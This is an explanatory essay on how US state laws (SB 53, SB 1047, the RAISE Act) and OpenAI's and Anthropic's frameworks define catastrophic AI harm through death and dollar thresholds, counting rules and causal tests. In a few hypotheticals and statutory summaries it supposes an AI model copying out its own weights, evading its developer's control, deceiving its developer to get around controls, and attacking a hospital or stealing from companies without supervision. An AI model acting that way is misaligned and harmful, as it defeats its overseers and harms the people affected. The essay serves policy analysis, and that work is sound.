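# Defining Catastrophic AI Harm with One Threshold for Every Deployment

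## What a harm threshold measures, and what can vary between deployments

Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers use the term "catastrophic AI harm" for the worst outcomes an AI system might help cause, such as a mass poisoning or a crippling cyberattack. Many of them define it by a magnitude threshold, which is a stated amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at or above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. California and New York, for example, both set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), by Anterola, Ball and colleagues. Such rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may supply one such model to many customers who use it for very different things, so it is not obvious that one threshold can work for all of them.

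On a public chat service, a model returns text, so any harm has to pass through a person who acts on it. A power company might instead connect the same model to its own systems, and the possible harm then depends largely on which systems. *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024), a paper on AI services for electricity grids, mentions voltage and frequency control and load balancing as possible uses. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial equipment in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the NSA (2025) announced on 3 December. They expect these models to be used mostly in business offices, perhaps on exported data. The power company's model might therefore only summarize maintenance records, but it might also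 be able to send commands to the grid.

Suppose 60 people die in each setting, in one because a user followed the chat service's instructions for making a poison, and in the other because a wrong command blacked out a city during a heatwave. Should "catastrophic" mean the same thing in both?

### Three questions inside one word

People who ask whether a deployment is catastrophic may be asking which outcomes count as catastrophes, how likely this deployment is to cause one, or what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

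Which outcomes count as catastrophic seems to be the only question we can answer without knowing the deployment. If the threshold is 50 deaths and a model contributes to an event that kills 60 people, the event exceeds the threshold whether the model was deployed behind a chat window or a control panel.

Nobody can estimate likelihood that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the likelihood and severity of loss of control, meaning outcomes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, depend heavily on where and how people deploy the systems. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report's point about severity is consistent with the last paragraph, because the setting changes how much harm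 a failure is likely to do, and so how often outcomes exceed the threshold, while where to set the threshold is a separate choice.

The level of risk people will tolerate also depends on the setting. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, describes acceptable risk as highly contextual and specific to the application. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. It lists the value judgments behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. In an example from outside AI, it notes that American oil and gas facilities must observe stricter limits where vulnerable people are concerned, in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.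 Ten deaths count as the same amount of harm in those places, but the rule-makers accept a lower probability of them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pushed the case for context further in *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer safety questions about a model alone. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. This dispute is about where to assess and reduce danger, so one could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's case and still define a catastrophe by the same number of deaths in every deployment.

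Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, question the threshold figure itself. Their example is goal misspecification, a known fault in which developers give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage or some foreseeable number of deaths, and who decides. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the harm itself. This answers the first question, because a magnitude threshold classifies outcomes. The same fault could be present in the chat service and the grid tool, and it would deserve attention in both even if it could cause 60 deaths only in the grid tool. The second question remains, since choosing a number does not settle who should choose it.

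### Severity, exposure and three kinds of threshold

A handful of terms recur throughout the subject. The figures in the examples are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad an outcome is if it happens, apart from how likely it is | A blackout that kills 200 people |
| Likelihood | The probability that the outcome happens, over a stated period or number of uses | One chance in 10,000 per year |
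| Exposure | How many people, assets or opportunities for harm a system can reach in a given deployment | The 300,000 homes on the grid that the tool controls |
| Expected harm | The probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over outcomes | One in 10,000 times 200 deaths, or 0.02 deaths a year |
| Magnitude threshold | An amount of harm at or above which an outcome counts as catastrophic | 100 deaths in one event |
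| Capability threshold | A level of model ability that triggers safeguards, as a stand-in for risk | The model can break into a well-defended network unaided |
| Risk threshold | A limit that combines an amount of harm with the likelihood of it that people will tolerate | At most one chance in 100,000 per year of an event with 100 deaths |

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), severity covers both how many people an event affects and how badly it affects them. A threshold based only on deaths would miss an event that left a hundred thousand people without running water for a month.

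Expected harm needs a little arithmetic. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues write

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts or opportunities in a year, P is the probability that any one of them succeeds, and h is the harm when it does. They then add up the routes. The formula was built for deliberate misuse, but it carries over to accidents if N counts the occasions for failure. Say the chat service receives a million dangerous requests a year, each with a one-in-50-million chance of leading to a single death. That gives 0.02 expected deaths a year. Say the grid tool issues ten commands a year that could black out the city, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of going wrong, and that the blackout would kill 200 people. That also gives 0.02. By expected harm the two deployments are equal, yet only the grid tool could cause a single event above a line of 50 deaths.

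Multiplying probability by severity also works poorly for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of it would give an infinite product, which doesn't help anyone make a decision.

Capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They are practical because testers can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than its risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these thresholds as levels of capability at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Applying that definition requires some idea of how much harm is severe, so it implicitly includes a magnitude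 threshold. The underlying model has the same capabilities in a chat window and in a control room, so testing the model alone does not show how the two deployments differ. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk partly because risk also depends on how many malicious people use the model, how willing and competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

A magnitude threshold is also different from a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% on whether it expressed a fully quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI had specified the size of "severe harm" but gave no probabilities for it.

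### How people deploy the system, and where the harm falls

Deployment context means who uses a system, at what scale, in what surroundings, and with what tools, permissions and safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) breaks much of this into variables that a developer can adjust: how many users the system has, how many copies run at once, how long a chain of actions it can take, whether it has access to web browsing, code execution or robots, how freely users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and how closely the provider watches the outputs. The related term release condition means the form of access to the model, which may be internal use only, vetted customers, a public interface or downloadable weights.

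The danger an AI system poses depends on its use as well as its surroundings. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same military, one that only scans and transliterates archival documents and one that is actively used for targeting. They add that malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in high-stakes settings, but their consequences are likely to be worse, because one failure can set off others in complex systems that leave little time to respond. In the formula, moving the model from the chat service to the grid might raise h without changing P.

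It is harder to say how much of the total risk comes from such choices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, suggests that configuration can account for a large share, though it uses public descriptions of one assistant, OpenClaw, as an illustration and not as verified evidence. NIST also notes that the organization that develops a system often has no information about how others may use it. Safety engineers deal with this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the chat service would not cover the grid tool.

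Even with all of that fixed, the harm can vary with where it occurs. The same tool, with the same permissions, could make the same mistake in two cities that differ in population, wealth and infrastructure, such as whether hospitals have working generators. Population and infrastructure change how many people die, and a threshold set in deaths reflects that without any adjustment. Differences in wealth are harder to handle with a threshold set in dollars. If the failure ends in fires that destroy 10,000 homes, the loss is $2 billion at $200,000 per home and $200 million at $20,000 per home. The fires would exceed a $1 billion threshold in the rich city but not in the poor one, though as many families would have lost their homes. *AI Harmonics* (2025) treats the spread of harm across groups as a separate quantity to measure, which no single total can capture.

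Differences in local wealth seem a better argument against a context-free definition of catastrophic harm than differences between deployments, such as a chat window and a control room. Local wealth changes what a threshold in dollars means, whereas a deployment's tools, users and safeguards change only how likely an outcome is to cross it.

### What a usable line has to specify

A magnitude threshold needs a unit, a number, a counting rule and a causal test. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict when they apply a risk threshold, and that standard fits magnitude thresholds too.

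Deaths, injuries and money are the usual units, but there are others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a severity scale with separate columns for physical harm, infrastructure, property and finance, among other things. Joining two units with an "or" also implies an exchange rate between them, though presumably nobody intends it as a price. A threshold of fifty people or $1 billion implies $20 million a person. The top level of the survey's scale, at more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in property damage, implies about $100,000 a death.

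The numbers differ even more. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million fatalities as an example of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact about the blackout but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

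A counting rule sets which harms to add together, over what event or period, and from which causes, and it can matter as much as the threshold number. Anterola and colleagues note that California's law counts property damage from a single incident, whereas estimates of cybercrime tend to be annual. They cite FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 per complaint. The yearly total is more than 16 times $1 billion, while the average complaint is far below $1 billion. A chat service might well do small amounts of harm to many people, and a single-incident rule could then leave a very large total permanently below the threshold. A blackout does its damage in one incident, so the same rule would count that damage together. The counting rule can therefore treat two deployments differently even when both face the same number.

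The causal test determines when a harm counts as the model's doing. Under American state law, a harm counts if the model contributed materially to it, meaning that the model played a large enough part in causing it. Anterola and colleagues instead subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. If a poisoner would have killed 50 people unaided but kills 60 with the model's help, all 60 deaths count under state law, provided the help was material, but only 10 count under Anterola and colleagues' test.

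The right choices depend on what the threshold is for. A duty to report incidents needs a low threshold, since regulators want to hear about small failures and near misses before a large failure happens. Liability is decided after the event, when the deaths can be counted, and there the causal test matters most. Release decisions are made before any harm occurs. Almost any capable model could play some part in 50 deaths, so a developer who asked only whether that was possible might never release anything. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability might cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely it was. They warned that this can make capability thresholds too strict, because other things may prevent the harm, such as malicious people having no access to the model.

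## The 50-person and $1 billion line in American state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the state's version of the line. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish how they handle the worst risks. It applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

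AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses and damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The two numbers are the same for every deployment, but some of the wording around them applies very differently to different deployments.

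### What counts toward the two numbers

Because California's statute defines a risk, it covers likelihood as well as magnitude. The legislature put figures on the magnitude but described the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so the statute has no numerical risk threshold. Two developers could agree that some failure would kill 200 people and still disagree about whether a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is material.

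The statute covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model, with almost no distinction between deployment contexts. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which would include both a public chat service and downloadable weights. "Use" includes the developer's internal work, and "storage" includes weights on a server that someone might steal. The 50-person threshold applies however narrowly a developer releases the model, although a narrower release may well make the harm less likely.

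A power company's use of the model is not the developer's own conduct, but harm at the company could still count if making the model available materially contributed to it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this and wanted the bill to state that a developer's obligations don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing. The enacted text has no such exemption.

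It also doesn't define "materially contribute". California's previous attempt at such a law, SB 1047, used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often look for a "but-for" cause, which means checking whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's activities. "Contribute" seems a weaker test, since something can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to write an attack but could have bought similar software from a criminal forum. The model is hardly a but-for cause, but a court might well decide that it contributed materially.

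The statute counts people and property damage separately, so an incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would meet neither threshold. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count equally, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be just enough to meet the threshold for people, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths.

For the $1 billion threshold, "property" includes intangible property, which presumably covers stolen cryptocurrency. A separate clause excludes losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and data, and the company's market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count, and the attack would fall below the threshold. The treatment of other indirect losses is less clear. Much of the cost of a blackout comes from closed shops and idle factories, and lost business is not obviously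 "damage to, or loss of, property". A draft from July 2025 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which seems slightly broader.

### The list of model conduct

An incident counts only if the model does at least one of the following:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
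- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under these conditions, whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on context. The previous section described two events that each killed 60 people, a poisoning that a chat service helped with and a heatwave blackout that a grid tool caused. The poisoning could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 if the poison amounted to a chemical weapon and the model's help was at an expert level. The blackout probably could not, because nobody was making a weapon, the command was a mistake rather than an attack, and the tool never evaded anyone's control, since the power company had given it permission to send commands. The blackout also probably wouldn't qualify as murder without human supervision, which the law lists, because an honest mistake is not usually murder.

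So the definition mostly leaves out accidents caused by systems acting within their permissions, however many people die. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to apply the threshold to AI in hospitals, factories or power grids. It may matter less for the law's own purpose, since the duties fall on the companies that train models, and those companies often know little about the sites where customers use the models.

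The human oversight condition also makes the definition depend on how someone sets up a system. If an AI agent breaks into a bank on its own and destroys $2 billion of property, the damage counts. If a criminal uses the same model for the same attack but supervises each step, it doesn't, at least under that item. The rule was different two months earlier. *SB 53* (2025), written by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a version whose list included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with nothing about supervision. For other crimes, that version covered conduct with "limited human intervention", whereas the final law covers only conduct with no meaningful intervention. A legislature might understandably treat a supervised attack as the human's crime and leave it to ordinary criminal law, although the bank's losses are the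 same either way.

Some exclusions depend on context too. The law leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so whether a harm counts can depend on who is using the model. It also leaves out risks from information that a model provides if people can already find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, the largest of which are frontier models). This exclusion depends on what is on the internet at the time, so whether it applies could change after a model's release even if the model stays the same.

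The drafters had trouble getting the exclusion right. An early version of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) pointed out that this might excuse the creator of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee proposed excluding publicly accessible information instead, but acknowledged that this also left a gap, since the information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it. SB 53 closes that gap by specifying a source other than a foundation model.

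Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. This exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### How the line got to 50

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. An early version of SB 1047, as described by the Senate Judiciary Committee, set the threshold at "mass casualties" for weapons and $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by an autonomous model. By June 2024, those cyberattacks and crimes could also qualify by causing mass casualties. The bill never said how many casualties were enough. Unlike SB 53, it also had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the same main elements in its account of the bill's reporting duties.

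SB 1047 was the stricter bill but had the vaguer definition. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and a developer who broke its rules could have faced penalties tied to the cost of training. Developers would have had good reason to want to know whether 30 deaths counted as mass casualties.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, which the September 2025 committee analysis reprints, he complained that the bill did not consider whether people deployed a system in high-risk environments or used it for critical decisions, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He objected more to the scope of the duties than to the definition of harm. SB 1047's definition depended on context in one way that SB 53's does not, because it counted cyberattacks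 only if they were on critical infrastructure. SB 53 addresses Newsom's objections mainly by requiring much less of developers, with disclosure in place of a ban on risky releases.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Assembly committee presents SB 53's definition as a response to that advice, and argues that each listed kind of conduct would once have required expert knowledge. This is a reason for the list and for excluding public information, but not for setting the line at 50 people rather than 500.

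| Version | People | Money | How it counts incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, a single incident or multiple related ones |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

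The Assembly committee came closest to giving a reason for the figures in its July 2025 analysis, where it wrote that the "high threshold" captures "only the most dire situations". That explains why the threshold is high, but it would justify 50, 100 or 1,000 people equally well. In September the committee repeated the surrounding passage without that sentence. It also listed how recent amendments had narrowed the bill, but did not mention the drop from 100 people to 50, which widened it. The statute's opening findings give no reason for the figure either. The lower number may have been a concession to supporters, who had lost so much else, including independent audits, but nothing in the committee's account confirms that. Because the dollar figure stayed at $1 billion, the change also doubled the implied exchange rate from $10 million a person to $20 million.

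New York's RAISE Act originally set the line at 100 people, but an amendment in March 2026 lowered it to 50. Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026. A shared figure is useful because a developer can assess its models once for several states. But it is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number, because the state laws probably reflect one judgment rather than several separate ones.

### What developers must do about it

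Under SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what large developers must document and report. The law does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk, and crossing the line carries no automatic penalty. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those measures before it deploys the model or uses it extensively inside the company. With each new model it must publish a summary of its assessments, and about every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. A developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

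The law lets developers choose their capability thresholds and any limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. Two companies could hold the same model to very different safety standards and both comply, as long as each published its approach and followed it. The law also addresses deployment context by requiring developers to disclose a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company could also assess internal use and public release quite differently while measuring both against the same 50-person and $1 billion line.

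The law sets separate and mostly lower thresholds for reporting incidents. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, that results in any death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is reportable even if no one is hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

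The July draft set these triggers lower still. It would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to the weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. The September version removed both duties in order to limit reports to events that did actual harm, but this means developers would not have to report near misses, such as a theft of weights that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

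### One incident with 49 deaths, and 60 losses of $20 million

An AI agent that attacks a hospital network with no human supervision could kill 49 patients, seriously injure nobody else, and destroy $100 million of property without crossing either line. If two more patients were seriously injured, the attack would cross the line for people.

Less depends on this cutoff than one might think, even if it looks absurd, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what is foreseeable. If the developer could have foreseen that such an attack might kill hundreds, the risk was catastrophic before the attack, and the developer had to address it in the framework even if the attack killed only 49 people. If the model had escaped its developer's control, the first death would trigger a report. If a user had deliberately sent it to attack the hospital, it is less clear whether the developer would have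 to report the deaths. The wording could mean that the 49 deaths are harm from a catastrophic risk that came true, or that no such risk came true because the toll stayed below 51.

Suppose that a model, acting without supervision, steals $20 million from each of 60 companies. The total is $1.2 billion, but each theft is only 2% of the threshold, and California's definition doesn't add them together if they are separate incidents. The grammar makes it slightly unclear whether "arising from a single incident" applies to deaths as well as to property damage, but the committee's September analysis applies it to both. On that reading, 60 separate attacks that killed one person each wouldn't meet the threshold either.

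The reporting rules may miss the thefts too. Even if the developer lost control of the model, that alone would not be reportable, because nobody was hurt. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the developer might never have to report the $1.2 billion loss.

The total depends on what counts as one incident, and the statute doesn't define "incident" on its own. If one flaw in one model led to all 60 thefts on the same afternoon, a prosecutor could reasonably call that a single incident. The July draft would have made this easier, because it also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, 60 thefts by one gang would have counted toward the same total, but 60 thefts by unrelated gangs using the same model might not have. SB 1047 had a similar rule for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which it counted over "multiple related incidents". These rules group harms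 by the human plan behind them, so they work less well for losses that have only a model in common.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI and supported SB 53, took a different approach in a July 2026 model bill. The bill's definition counts harm either per event or over 12 months. It also includes disruption of infrastructure, so it could cover a long water outage that kills few people. Under the 12-month count, the 60 thefts would total $1.2 billion if they all happened within a year. Spread evenly over two years, they would total $600 million a year and again fall below a $1 billion line.

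A yearly total is also difficult to use because it grows with the number of users. Suppose fraud through a chat service costs an average of $2 per user per year. Losses would total $1.2 billion for a service with 600 million users and $120 million for one with 60 million. Only the larger service would cross a $1 billion line, although neither is more dangerous to the average user. A harm could therefore become catastrophic merely because a product became popular. This might be the right result, since the larger service does ten times as much damage, but it makes exposure part of the definition of catastrophe. A 12-month rule would also have to specify whether to add up losses from one deployment, one model or all of a developer's models.

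California's rule avoids these problems by not counting accumulated harm. That makes some sense for preventing sudden disasters that overwhelm emergency services, but less for preventing very large harms in general. Legislators could have kept both rules and attached different duties to each, perhaps emergency planning for single incidents and public reporting for yearly totals.

### Whether an arbitrary line is good enough

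The obvious defense of the 50-person line is that every legal line is somewhat arbitrary. A driver at 66 miles an hour isn't noticeably more dangerous than one at 65, but a speed limit has to be some number, and drivers are better off knowing it than guessing what a judge would consider fast. SB 1047, by contrast, used the term "mass casualties" without giving a number. Industry groups that opposed parts of SB 53 made a similar argument for clear lines. The Assembly committee quotes their objections to the whistleblower rules, in which they asked for "a brightline threshold" and complained that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were subjective.

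This defense seems right for the number itself. A developer who assesses a biological weapons risk before release might estimate that an attack would kill anywhere from 10 to 10,000 people. When estimates are that rough, it hardly matters whether the line is at 50 or 100, because the developer will have to take the risk seriously either way. Crossing the line also has fairly mild consequences. If the law banned releases or imposed heavy damages above 50 casualties, legislators would need a much better reason for choosing 50 than any they seem to have written down.

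The single-incident rule is harder to defend this way. A speed limit is arbitrary in where it sets the line, but the single-incident rule determines which harms are counted together, and no choice of threshold makes up for harm the rule leaves out. Lowering the threshold to $500 million would not cover the 60 thefts. The legislature would have to set it below $20 million to cover them individually, and then a single large theft would count as a catastrophe. The list of conduct has the same problem. The heatwave blackout falls outside the definition whether the threshold is 50 deaths or five, because the tool did none of the listed things.

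SB 53's numbers are precise, but "serious injury", "materially contribute" and "incident" are not, and a dispute about a real event would probably be about those words. The legislature considered this kind of problem when deciding which companies to regulate. It told the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can verify a casualty count fairly well after a disaster, but beforehand the count is a forecast, and they can check only the reasoning behind it.

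People who accept an arbitrary threshold usually expect to be able to revise it. The working group recommended that policymakers have ways to update specific values and to change the metrics altogether, though it was discussing the thresholds for which models and companies a law should cover. SB 53 follows that advice only for those thresholds. By January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds will stay the same unless legislators amend them on their own initiative.

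Inflation will lower SB 53's $1 billion threshold in real terms but won't change its 50-person threshold. A June 2024 mark-up of SB 1047 contains a clause that adjusts the bill's dollar amounts for inflation every year, but SB 53 has no such clause. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will buy about what $744 million bought in 2025.

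## The higher lines drawn by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic published definitions of catastrophe before California passed SB 53, and their thresholds are much higher than the law's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "severe harm" without defining it.

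OpenAI's figure for people is newer than its figure for money. In December 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same range of economic damage but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Like SB 1047's "mass casualties", that phrase is vague, and "thousands" is at least more specific.

Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the policy's definition, which covers large-scale devastation that is "directly caused" by an AI model and would not have happened otherwise. Its examples are a death toll in the thousands and damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this definition may not reflect its current position.

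OpenAI's definition may not last either. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

### How much higher the lines are

"Thousands" presumably means at least 2,000 people, and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion. OpenAI's threshold would then be 40 times the state laws' figure for people and 200 times their figure for money. On the loosest reading, 1,000 people and $100 billion, it would be 20 times and 100 times those figures.

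The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the British government's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum acknowledges that AI developers have no standard definition, but it describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's threshold for people harmed is therefore fairly close to the British one, while its threshold for economic damage is about ten times the Forum's figure.

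| Definition | People | Money | Implied amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| British risk register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | £20 million |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | $100 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $100 million |

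The last column takes "thousands" as 2,000, "tens of billions" as 20 billion and "hundreds of billions" as 200 billion.

The dollar comparison is rough, because SB 53 counts damage to property while OpenAI counts "economic damage", which would naturally include lost business. Suppose hackers stop card payments across a country for two weeks. They destroy $400 million of data and equipment, and shops and factories lose $250 billion in sales. The attack would cross OpenAI's line but perhaps not California's, even though OpenAI's dollar figure is 200 times as high.

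The definitions also differ on causation. State law requires a model to have contributed materially to the harm, whereas Anthropic's 2023 wording required the model to have caused it directly and to have been necessary for it. If a terrorist group used a model to engineer a virus, then released it and killed 5,000 people, the model wouldn't have directly caused the deaths in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic named this kind of misuse as one of the two main sources of catastrophic risk, so it presumably meant "directly" loosely. The necessity requirement is harder to read loosely. If the group could have made the same virus by hiring a biologist, the deaths wouldn't count under Anthropic's wording, though they might under state law.

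### Harms that fall between the lines

Suppose OpenAI's staff think a new model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 300 people. That death toll is well below the company's own line, but OpenAI still has to cover the risk in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the toll is well above California's line.

OpenAI wrote a second document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses the state figures of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, along with the words "materially contribute", and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. So the company now works with two definitions, one for regulators and one of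 its own.

SB 53 doesn't forbid OpenAI from releasing the model in this example. But OpenAI commits in its governance framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until added safeguards reduce that risk enough. The commitment has some legal force, since California can fine OpenAI for breaking it. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and a developer that promised less would have to give the state little more than an assessment and the required disclosures.

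For weapons and hacking, OpenAI looks for the same abilities in a model whether its threshold is 51 deaths or 2,000, a 40-fold difference. The governance framework, which has the lower threshold, describes its middle tier for cyberattacks as a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", almost exactly as the Preparedness Framework describes its "High" level. The top tier similarly repeats the "Critical" level, and the tiers for biological and chemical weapons match in the same way.

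This could mean that the capability thresholds are already strict enough for smaller disasters, or that they hardly depend on the number of deaths. The way OpenAI derives the thresholds suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth.

### From a death toll to a capability threshold

Having defined severe harm, OpenAI asks which abilities of a model could lead to it. It tracks an ability closely only if five conditions hold:

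- There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe by the company's definition.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement.

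OpenAI's definition has no counting rule to specify whether thousands must die in one incident, but the last condition partly makes up for this. Suppose AI-assisted scams cost the public $300 billion over ten years. The total exceeds the threshold, but the losses build up slowly enough for banks and police to respond, so OpenAI could reasonably leave scams out of the framework.

OpenAI works out how harm might happen in each risk area and writes capability thresholds to match. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

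Neither threshold mentions a number of deaths. OpenAI uses the number earlier, to decide whether biological weapons belong on the list at all. The company thinks a new pathogen could kill millions, so biological weapons would be on the list under almost any definition. Raising the line from 2,000 deaths to 20,000 would not remove them or change either threshold.

The link is weaker still for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nobody could confidently convert that effect into a number of deaths. OpenAI is concerned that research might eventually accelerate until the company could no longer oversee its systems, with harms that are hard to predict.

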